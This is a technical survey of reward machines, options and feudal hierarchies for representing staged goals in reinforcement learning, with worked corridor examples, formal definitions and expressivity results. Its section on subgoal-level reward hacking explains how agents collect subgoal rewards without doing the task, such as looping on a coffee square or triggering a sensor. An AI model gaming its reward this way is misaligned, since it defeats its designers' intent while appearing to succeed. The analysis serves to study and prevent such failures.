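# Reward Machines, Options and Feudal Hierarchies: Representing Goals Whose Subgoals Change with the Stage of a Task

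## Goals that change with the stage of a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and someone has to write the rule that produces it. That rule is awkward to write for tasks that come in stages, because what the agent should pursue depends on what has already happened. A courier, for example, should drive to the depot to collect a parcel, but once the parcel is in the van, the courier should drive to the delivery address.

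Researchers represent such goals in three main ways. A reward machine is a small automaton (a set of stages joined by arrows) that tracks progress through the task and supplies the reward for the current stage. An option is a course of action that runs over many steps, with its own stopping rule and often its own reward. A feudal hierarchy splits the agent into a manager, which sets goals, and a worker, which acts and earns reward for reaching them. All three divide a task into subgoals, which are intermediate conditions for the agent to bring about at one stage. They also share the weakness that the agent may find a way to earn a subgoal's reward without advancing the task.

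### States, returns and Q-learning

Most of the field models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes reward count for less the later it comes. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the agent's aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return:

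Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The Q-function of a policy, Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent that had the Q-function of the best policy would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning estimates that function from experience, without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects its estimate:

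Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. The first step into a final square that gives a reward of 1 raises the estimate for that step to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the step before it, that earlier step's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and so the value of a distant reward spreads back towards the start. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge on the correct values provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

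Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn about one policy from steps taken while the agent follows another. Its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next. This is useful for tasks in stages because an agent can learn about several subgoals from a single walk through a building, including some it was not pursuing.

### The coffee task

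Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated their method with an office building laid out as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square and delivers it by stepping on the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The building also has mail to collect and four squares, A to D, to patrol. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything, and the reward is 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. In the later version, described in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), breaking a decoration ends the episode (the current attempt) with no reward.

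If the state is just the agent's position, the reward function cannot make the reward for entering the office depend on whether the agent fetched coffee first. An agent that fetches coffee and one that walks straight to the office can both enter from the same neighbouring square by the same action. Then s, a and s′ are identical in the two cases, so r(s, a, s′) must give both agents the same reward. The agents differ only in what they did several steps earlier, which is not an input to the function.

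A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and non-Markov if it also depends on earlier history. The delivery reward is non-Markov if the state is only a position. Decorations don't make the reward non-Markov as long as breaking one ends the episode, because there are no later rewards for the breakage to affect. If the episode continued, the reward would also have to depend on whether a decoration had been broken.

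Policies have the same limitation. Suppose the building is just a corridor of five squares, with coffee at square 1, the office at square 5 and the agent starting at square 3. The agent has to go left at squares 3 and 2 to reach the coffee, then right at both on the way to the office. A policy with one fixed action per square can reach the coffee, but it will then move back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. A policy that picks a direction at random at every square will eventually deliver the coffee, but only by chance.

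Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records whether the agent has coffee as well as where it stands, square 3 becomes two states, one with coffee and one without, and both the reward and the best policy fit the standard model again. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the general point that rewards that are non-Markov over the environment's states can be Markov over pairs of an environment state and a stage. Memory is also useful outside staged tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) gives every agent an internal state that it updates after each observation. The coffee record, a single bit, is about the smallest useful example of such a state.

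Adding that bit by hand and running ordinary Q-learning works, but it gives the learner no indication that the task has two stages, or that the walk from square 3 to the office is the same with or without a cup. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to withhold this structure, because someone has to program the reward function anyway, and an agent with access to the program may learn faster than one that only sees the rewards it outputs.

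### Three designs

Feudal hierarchies are the oldest of these designs. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a chain of managers that learned to find a goal in a maze, with each level working on a finer division of the maze than the level above. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, where they looked for the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that could handle courses of action of any length. Reward machines date from the 2018 paper with the coffee grid. Options and feudal hierarchies belong to hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents that make decisions on more than one timescale. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, survey that field with options as their main formalism and treat manager-worker designs as closely related.

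The designs part ways over who chooses the current subgoal, who pays for it, and what makes it change. ("Who" is loose talk: a manager here is a table of Q-values or a neural network.)

The three methods differ in how the subgoal is chosen. With a reward machine, the designer chooses the subgoals in advance by specifying the stages and the transitions between them. The machine can branch, for example when the agent needs both coffee and mail and can fetch either first, and the agent's policy then decides which branch to take. With options, a higher-level policy picks a new option each time the previous one ends. In a feudal hierarchy, the manager sets the subgoal by issuing a command, and it learns from its own reward which commands are worth issuing.

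The three approaches differ more sharply in how they assign reward. A reward machine gives the task's own reward, in amounts the designer has written into it. An option need not have a reward, but when an agent has to learn one, the designer commonly attaches a pseudo-reward to its subgoal, which Klissarov and colleagues distinguish from the environment's reward. A feudal worker is rewarded by its manager for obeying, whether or not obeying helps with the task.

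A reward machine changes the subgoal when an event matches a transition out of its current state. A labelling function produces these events by mapping what happens in the environment to names such as "coffee". An option stops according to a termination condition, which gives a probability of stopping in each state. In the feudal maze, control returns to a manager when the agent crosses from one region to another on that manager's coarse map.

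A reward machine describes the reward for the whole task, whereas options and managers organise behaviour and take the task reward as given. The corridor shows the difference. Suppose the agent has two options, "go to the coffee" and "go to the office". At square 3 the higher policy picks the coffee option, which ends at square 1, and there it picks the office option, which ends at square 5. The delivery succeeds even though the higher policy uses only position, because the option in progress serves as memory. As Sutton and colleagues point out, the agent's action now depends on the option it is following as well as on the state. But the options do not determine whether a delivery should be rewarded. An agent that picks the office option at square 3 arrives without coffee by the same last step, so a reward based on position is the same in both cases. Because the designs handle different parts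 of the problem, a designer can combine them by training options on top of a reward machine.

### Reward hacking at the level of subgoals

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The agent often optimises exactly the reward the designer wrote down, even though the designer wanted something else. The same work distinguishes flaws in the reward signal from bugs or gaps in the environment that let the agent bypass the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy reward (the one the designer wrote) is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected true return.

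Subgoal-level reward hacking means earning a subgoal's reward in a way that does not serve the overall task. Suppose a designer wants to avoid a non-Markov reward in the five-square corridor, and so gives 0.5 for every step onto the coffee square and 0.5 for reaching the office, which ends the episode. The reward can now be computed from position alone. With γ = 0.9 and discounting from the first arrival at the coffee, an agent that goes on to deliver it gets a return of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.83. An agent that steps off the coffee square and back on forever gets 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.63. A correct implementation of Q-learning will therefore learn to step back and forth instead of delivering the coffee.

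An agent may also earn the reward without reaching the subgoal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task, and any design that moves to the next stage when it detects an event depends on some such sensor. Feudal hierarchies raise a different difficulty, because they deliberately reward workers for reaching subgoals that may turn out to be useless. Dayan and Hinton wanted a worker to earn its reward even when the manager had set the wrong goal, so that the lower levels could become competent before the agent had ever reached the top-level goal. This is sensible early in training, but whether it stays harmless depends on the manager learning to set better goals.

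### Terms of comparison

A comparison of the three designs has to start with expressiveness, meaning which stage-dependent goals each design can represent. Examples of such goals are getting coffee before going to the office, collecting coffee and mail in either order, and patrolling indefinitely.

Learnability also matters. It covers how much experience an agent needs to learn a good policy, whether that policy is the best available, and whether the agent can discover the stages when nobody supplies them. Klissarov and colleagues observe that hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data, and that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task directly. Discovery is therefore easiest to justify when the agent will reuse the hierarchy on many tasks.

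Exposure to subgoal-level reward hacking is how far an agent can raise its subgoal reward without advancing the task. Subgoal rewards that make a task easier to learn tend to increase this exposure. Designers add a separate reward for fetching coffee because it gives the agent something to learn from long before its first delivery, but the corridor example shows that an agent can collect such a reward without advancing the task. A subgoal reward can also lead to a worse route when the agent does complete the task. The office grid has more than one coffee square, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that an option with a bonus for reaching coffee will head for the nearest one, even if going to a more distant one would make the whole trip to the office better.

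## Reward machines and how they select the current reward

The coffee task needs one bit of memory, and longer tasks need more. A reward machine stores this memory in its machine state, which represents the current stage of the task. After each of the agent's actions, the machine receives the events that just occurred, updates its state (which usually stays the same) and outputs a reward.

### The definition

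A designer starts by choosing a set P of event symbols. Each symbol is a statement that is true or false at a given step, such as "coffee", which is true when the agent steps on a coffee square. Toro Icarte and colleagues then define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode begins.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of them in U. The episode ends when the machine reaches one. For a task that never ends, F is empty.
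- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state u and the set σ of symbols that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward output. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number. In the full form, δᵣ(u) is a whole reward function r(s, a, s′), which applies for as long as the machine is in u.

The machine receives information about the environment only through a labelling function L, which maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of symbols that are true of it. In the office grid, L only has to look up what is on the square the agent has entered. In the 2018 definition, L depended only on the resulting state. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) extended it to the whole step, which makes it easier to define events that involve a change, such as a movement. For a physical robot, L is perception software that can be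 wrong, and a later section discusses this problem.

In a diagram of a simple reward machine, each arrow between states shows a reward and a condition, which can combine several symbols. For example, a machine in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. The last arrow has the condition "blue and not triangle".

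The coffee machine has two states in U. In u₀ the agent has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has some.

| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The words "and no decoration" matter only if a decoration can share a square with something else. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 version, the arrow for delivery required only "office", so an agent that broke a decoration on the office square would still have collected its reward.

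### A successful and a failed episode

Take the five-square corridor again, with coffee at square 1, the office at square 5 and the agent starting at square 3, and add a sixth square beyond the office that holds a decoration. An agent that fetches the coffee and delivers it produces this sequence:

| Step | Move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 2 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
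| 2 | 2 to 1 | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | 3 to 4 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | 4 to 5 | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

An agent that sets off in the other direction and keeps going produces this one:

| Step | Move | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
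| 3 | 5 to 6 | decoration | u₀ → end | 0 |

Both episodes include the move from square 4 to square 5, and the labelling function returns the same event for it each time. The reward is 1 in one episode and 0 in the other because the machine is in a different state. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, the machine stays in u₀, and the agent could still turn round and fetch the coffee. The episode fails only if the agent breaks the decoration.

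### When a number is not enough

P is finite, so a simple machine can output only finitely many different rewards, and it can only distinguish between steps that have different labels. That is too limited for some tasks, such as one that Toro Icarte and colleagues use with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that chooses how much force to apply at each of six joints. The robot has to run back and forth between two points, A and B. It receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step that grows with the square of the forces it applies. The forces vary continuously, so the penalty can take infinitely many values. In the full form of a reward machine, each state outputs a reward function that includes the penalty as a formula over the action.

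Any simple machine can be rewritten in the full form. Given the labelling function L, setting δᵣ′(u)(s, a, s′) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) produces a full machine that outputs the same reward as the simple one on every sequence of steps. Most of the published examples are simple machines, because in a task such as coffee delivery the reward depends only on events.

### The product process

Pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state, over which the reward is Markov, are the states of the product process, a new Markov decision process with the same actions and the same discount factor. Its transition probabilities and rewards, for as long as u is not terminal, are:

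p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

Only s, u, a and s′ appear on the right-hand sides. Earlier history can affect the reward only through the machine state u, which is now part of the state. The machine adds no randomness, because its current state and the agent's latest step determine its next state.

In the corridor, the pairs ⟨3, u₀⟩ and ⟨3, u₁⟩ each have their own Q-values. With γ = 0.9, an agent without coffee that goes left and then acts optimally delivers on its sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it goes right first, it delivers two steps later, for a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. With coffee, going right is better, with a return of 0.9 compared with 0.9³, or about 0.73, for going left.

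Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product process as under the reward machine, so the same policies are optimal in both. Any algorithm for ordinary Markov decision processes therefore applies unchanged. Q-learning keeps its convergence guarantee and only needs a table Q(s, u, a) in place of Q(s, a). The agent can compute u by running the machine on the labels. However, the table is |U| times as large, and plain Q-learning learns the values for each stage separately. The section on training covers faster methods that use the machine's structure.

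The guarantee covers only the reward that the machine outputs, which may be narrower than the designer's goal. If the machine requires coffee before mail, Q-learning will find the best way to fetch them in that order, even in a building where the other order is quicker.

### Sequences, choices, loops and safety conditions

Sequences are the easiest pattern to build. Each subgoal has a machine state with one arrow to the next state, so n subgoals in a fixed order need n states plus a terminal state. Events that occur out of order don't change the machine's state.

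When subgoals can be completed in any order, the machine branches and the branches later rejoin. In the task of bringing both coffee and mail to the office, "coffee" leads from u₀ to u₁ and "mail" leads from u₀ to u₂. The agent still needs mail in u₁ and coffee in u₂, and getting the missing item leads from either state to u₃, where the agent only has to go to the office. Allowing any order requires more states, since with n items to collect the machine needs a state for every subset the agent might be holding, or 2ⁿ in all.

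A task can also include two sequences that the agent may interleave. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested agents in a box of moving coloured balls, where one task was to touch red, green and blue in that order and cyan, magenta and yellow in that order, switching between the sequences at any point. The machine has to record progress from 0 to 3 on each sequence, which gives 16 combinations, including the finished task.

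A loop is an arrow back to an earlier state. The patrol machine has four states, one for each of the squares A, B, C and D that the agent must reach in turn. When the agent reaches D in the last state, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and returns to u₀. It has no terminal states, so the agent can keep earning 1 per round for as long as it runs. Crossing C when B is next has no effect.

Safety conditions add an arrow from every state to a terminal state, like the two "decoration" arrows in the coffee machine. Stricter versions of the coloured-ball tasks do the same for touching any colour except the next one in the sequence, which counts as failure. Such an arrow deters the agent only if continuing has a higher expected return than stopping. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step until it finishes, and breaking a decoration ends the episode with no added penalty, the agent can break one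 to avoid further negative reward.

### Machines written by hand and machines translated from logic

For small tasks, people write the machine directly. Toro Icarte and colleagues did this for ten object-making tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft. Earlier work had specified these tasks as fixed sequences of subgoals, but they removed every ordering that the task didn't need. To make a bed, for example, the agent may now gather grass at any time before it uses the workbench.

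Reward machines become awkward to write by hand as the number of conditions grows, and many engineers already have other languages for describing behaviour over time. Camacho and colleagues proposed translating such languages into reward machines as a common format, so that one learning algorithm could work with all of them. The languages they list include regular expressions, several temporal logics, and parts of the specification language TLA+ and the agent programming language Golog.

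The best known of these is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary true-or-false logic. Camacho and colleagues write the task of making a bridge, by collecting wood and iron in either order and then using the factory, as:

eventually (wood ∧ eventually factory) ∧ eventually (iron ∧ eventually factory)

This is enough to ensure that the factory comes last, because the formula requires the agent to use the factory after whichever material it collects second, and therefore after both.

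Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but a reward machine has to output a reward after every step, when the history is still finite. Translations from LTL to reward machines therefore use versions of the logic for finite sequences, or parts of LTL in which a finite history is enough to determine whether a formula holds. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists the inability to express specifications over infinite sequences as a limitation of reward machines.

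A specification in Camacho and colleagues' scheme is a set of pairs (r : φ), each of which gives reward r at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula φ. Once the agent has made a bridge, the formula above remains true forever, so the agent would collect r on every later step, which the designer may not intend. Their formula for the coffee task prevents this. It requires the agent to always avoid decorations and to eventually reach the coffee and then the office. It also requires that, after getting coffee, the agent be at the office at the final step of the history and at no earlier one. The history satisfies this last requirement only on the first delivery, so the agent receives the reward of 1 only once.

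The translation has two steps. Existing tools first turn each formula φₖ into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads the same events and is in an accepting state exactly when the history satisfies φₖ. The reward machine then runs all n automata side by side. Its state is the tuple (q₁, …, qₙ) of their states, and its reward is the sum

ρ(q, σ) = Σₖ rₖ · 1[δₖ(qₖ, σ) ∈ Fₖ]

where δₖ and Fₖ are the transition function and accepting states of automaton k, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. With a single formula and r = 1, the machine gives 1 for each transition into an accepting state and 0 otherwise, which is the form that *Skill Machines* (2022) uses.

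Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same rewards as the original specification, and that if automaton k has mₖ states, the machine needs at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. The more serious risk is in converting the formulas to automata, because for several of these logics the automaton's size can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Camacho and colleagues point to software that handles this conversion well in practice.

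### Machines built from plans

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) notes that a machine translated from an abstract formula may reveal little of the task's structure, while a more detailed formula may prescribe an order that the task doesn't require. An alternative is to describe the environment's high-level actions and let a planner work out the stages, as in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020). Its symbolic models list what each action needs and what it changes. For instance, "use factory" needs wood and iron, uses up both and produces a bridge.

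A planner given such a model can return a sequential plan, which fixes the order of every action, or a partial-order plan, which fixes only the necessary orderings. Illanes and colleagues built each reward machine from a single plan of one kind or the other, and agents did better with the partial-order machines. But even a partial-order plan commits the agent to one set of actions. In Varricchione and colleagues' example, the agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed, and the better choice depends on where the agent starts.

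The maximally permissive machine covers every partial-order plan for the goal. Each state is a history of the high-level situations the agent has passed through, and an arrow leads from one history to a longer one if the longer one still begins one of the plans. The machine for the bridge has nine states, because wood followed by iron is a different history from iron followed by wood. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 0, so the shortest route has the highest return.

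Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every state, the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because this machine allows everything that each plan allows. The policy also takes the fewest possible steps overall if the planning model is adequate, meaning that the fastest solution passes through the stages of some plan in the model. If the model omits grass, for example, the machine has no branch for rope bridges.

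They tested the idea on three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 squares and 10 million training steps per agent. In all three, agents earned higher rewards with the permissive machine than with the single-plan machines, but took longer to converge. The comparison pools the single-plan agents, including those whose plan was bad for their map. On one map where the agent had to fetch either gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine and the agent whose only plan was to fetch the gem both finished in 60 steps. The agent with the rope-bridge plan for gold took 63 steps, and the one with the iron-bridge plan never finished. So the permissive machine mainly saves the designer from needing to know the right plan in advance. But it may be very large, because the number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

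### Symbolic reward machines

All of these machines need a labelling function, and somebody has to write one for each environment and keep extending it as new tasks call for new events. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove it by putting formulas over the raw observation on the arrows. If the observation is a position (x, y), the arrow for reaching a certain room might carry the condition 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where an ordinary machine would have the symbol "office". (Zhou and Li had used the same name for a different formalism in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), where conditions and rewards can depend on the whole history.)

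With formulas on the arrows, a machine could have no next state or more than one. Krug and Neider therefore require that, in each state, every observation satisfies the formula on at least one outgoing arrow, and never the formulas on two arrows that lead to different states. A program can check both requirements because the formulas are linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The product process then works as before, with pairs of observation and machine state, and Q-learning keeps its guarantee when the number of pairs is finite.

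Krug and Neider compared their method, QSRM, with QRM, the equivalent algorithm for ordinary reward machines. They used two three-stage tasks in the office, in a grid version and a continuous version, and one in a modified Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. In the modified version, the car had to climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle and almost stop, then climb the left-hand hill. QSRM and QRM performed identically. Both reached the optimum in the grid, and their neural-network versions did well in the continuous environments without reaching it. Plain Q-learning, which had no record of the past, did badly, as did a deep Q-network that received the last 100 states as input, even though those should have been enough to cover the steps of the task.

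The scores are identical because, as Krug and Neider explain, a symbolic machine can be turned into an ordinary reward machine for the same task by naming each formula and writing a labelling function that checks the formulas. The advantage of symbolic machines is convenience, because they run on standard environments that output only an observation and a reward. Someone still has to know which intervals of x and y make up the office, unless the agent infers the machine from experience. Krug and Neider also attempt this, and their approach belongs with the other methods for learning machines. Such formulas are easy to write for a position or a speed but would be very hard to write for a camera image, since no short list of inequalities over pixel values identifies a cup of coffee.

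## What a reward machine can and cannot express

A reward based on position alone can't express the coffee task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask the general question: in an environment with fixed states, actions and discount factor, which tasks can a designer convey with a Markov reward at all? The answer depends on what counts as a task, and they use three definitions:

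- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give all of them the same value from the start state, and every other policy a lower one.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The values must agree with it.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The discounted returns must agree with it.

The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current environment state. For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

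### A task that needs memory

Their counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. To keep the sums short, suppose that either action moves the agent to the other state. A policy's value is then a contribution from s₀ plus a contribution from s₁. Let f₁ and f₂ be the contribution from s₀ when the policy uses a₁ or a₂ there, and let g₁ and g₂ be the same for s₁. The four policies have these values:

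Acceptable: f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁

Unacceptable: f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂

Each pair adds up to f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂, so the unacceptable policies can't both be worse than the acceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two are as well. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help. A more familiar task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

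A reward machine can express the two-state task. It needs a starting state and one state for each possible previous action, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the previous one. The acceptable policies then receive 1 on every step after the first, and the other two receive nothing. But memory doesn't help with every counterexample. In another of Abel and colleagues' cases, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches, so both policies produce the same history and no reward can distinguish them.

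When a suitable Markov reward exists, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires them all to have equal value, and requires that value to exceed, by at least ε, the value of every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. It then maximises ε and returns the reward if the maximum is positive. Otherwise, no suitable Markov reward exists. Checking only these neighbouring policies is enough because any sequence of single-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must pass through one of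 them.

The algorithm requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards that can take any real value. If the designer allows only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

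### Finitely many kinds of history

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward, because that state can output the reward function. With more states, a machine can express a reward that depends on history, provided that the reward distinguishes only finitely many classes of history and that a regular expression describes each class. A regular expression is a pattern built from single steps by sequence, choice and repetition, such as "any steps without coffee, then coffee, then any steps". Finite automata recognise exactly these patterns. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on any other property of the history, and Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example.

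A reward machine can still do some counting. For example, it can reward every third delivery by cycling through three states. But it can't keep a count that has no upper limit.

No reward machine, whatever its size, can give the correct reward for every shift in the following task. A courier waits at the depot while any number of requests arrive, then makes deliveries and clocks off. The reward at clocking off is 1 if deliveries equal requests and 0 otherwise, and the environment state doesn't show how many requests are open. Take a reward machine with n states, including terminal ones, and n + 1 shifts that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, n requests. There are more shifts than machine states, so two of these openings, with i and j requests (i < j), must leave the machine in the same state. If the courier then makes i deliveries by the same moves in both shifts and clocks off, the machine receives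 the same events from the same state and gives the same reward both times. But the correct reward is 1 in the first shift and 0 in the second, where j − i requests are still open, so the machine is wrong in at least one of them.

The proof depends on the number of open requests being unlimited. If at most N are open at once, the machine needs N + 1 states and a terminal one. A request moves it up one state, a delivery moves it down one, and clocking off gives a reward of 1 only from the state for zero open requests. With N = 3, this machine could handle a shift with a million requests, as long as no more than three were open at once. A limit on the length of an episode also limits the number of open requests, so the practical obstacle is usually the size of the machine.

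*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* contrasts reward machines with ω-automata, which read infinite sequences. An ω-automaton can express the requirement that an agent keep returning to square A forever. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 for each visit, but the discounted return can then be higher for an agent that stops visiting A than for one that keeps returning. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is on A for its first ten steps and never again gets a return of about 6.5, while one that visits A on every tenth step forever gets about 0.6. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores a policy under a temporal-logic formula by the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. Under a formula that requires returning to A forever, the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

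### Adding a counter

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each counter holds a whole number that can't fall below zero. A transition can raise or lower a counter, and it can depend on whether the counter is at zero but not on its exact value. The courier's task then needs one state and one counter, which goes up with each request and down with each delivery. Clocking off gives a reward of 1 if the counter is at zero. An automaton that never changes its counters is an ordinary reward machine. One with two or more counters can compute anything a computer program can.

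Counters enlarge the state space, because each state of the product process is now a triple ⟨s, u, c⟩, where c lists the counter values. Bester and colleagues limit the length of an episode, which caps the counters and lets Q-learning keep its convergence guarantee. But two counters that can each reach 100 have about 10,000 combinations of values, and the agent needs Q-values for each combination in every environment state and machine state. To speed up learning, their algorithm uses each observed step to update the Q-values for all machine states and counter values. It extends the counterfactual updates for ordinary reward machines, which the section on training explains.

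In one experiment, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail in the office grid, make one coffee for each item, and deliver everything. The counting automaton had three non-terminal states and two counters. A reward machine for the same task needed a state for every combination of stage and counts, so it grew with the maximum amount of mail. The agent with the counting automaton also learned faster.

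In a second experiment, the agent had to visit one letter in a grid N times and later another letter N times, with N varying between episodes. One counting automaton covered every N, whereas the reward-machine agents had a separate machine and policy for each value. Some of the counting automaton's measured advantage comes from this use of separate machines, because a single reward machine could have covered all values of N up to a fixed cap. Its product process would have had as many states as the counting version has under the same cap. Counters make the automaton much easier to write and check, but they don't reduce the number of situations the agent has to learn about.

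### Adding a stack

Recording the order of events is harder than recording how many there were. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return to the exit by exactly the same path. On the way out, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, the top symbol is the last outward move not yet reversed, and the machine removes it when the agent makes the opposite move. A machine with one stack can express everything that a machine with one counter can and more, but a machine with two counters can express more than a machine with one stack.

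A policy that depends on the whole stack can be enormous. If each move puts one of four directions on the stack, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks of up to ten symbols. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that depend only on the top k symbols. With k = 1, there are just five cases (an empty stack or one of the four directions), which is enough in the maze because the top symbol determines the next correct move. A counting automaton can store the path as a number in base 4, but it has no similar shortcut, and for mirrored tasks like this one the number of counter values grows at least exponentially with the length of the episode.

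An agent that sees only the top of the stack can also miss information it needs. In another of their tasks, the stack holds one symbol for each of up to five paint stains, and the agent does best by requesting exactly one unit of soap per stain. An agent that sees only the top three symbols can't distinguish three stains from five, and only the agent that could see all five learned the optimal policy. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the restriction does no harm if all situations that look the same to the restricted policy have the same value and the same best actions. Checking that condition requires first solving the full problem with a cap on the stack's height.

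The agent that used only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. The full-stack agent and an agent with a counting automaton and plain Q-learning learned it only in the smallest maze. A second counting agent, which used Bester and colleagues' faster algorithm, learned it in none of them. Both counting agents had a limit on computing time per episode, which probably cut many episodes short because updating the counters took exponentially many operations. The results therefore reflect computing time as well as the amount of experience needed. On Bester and colleagues' letter task, which requires the agent to remember only one number, their faster algorithm and the top-symbol agent both did well.

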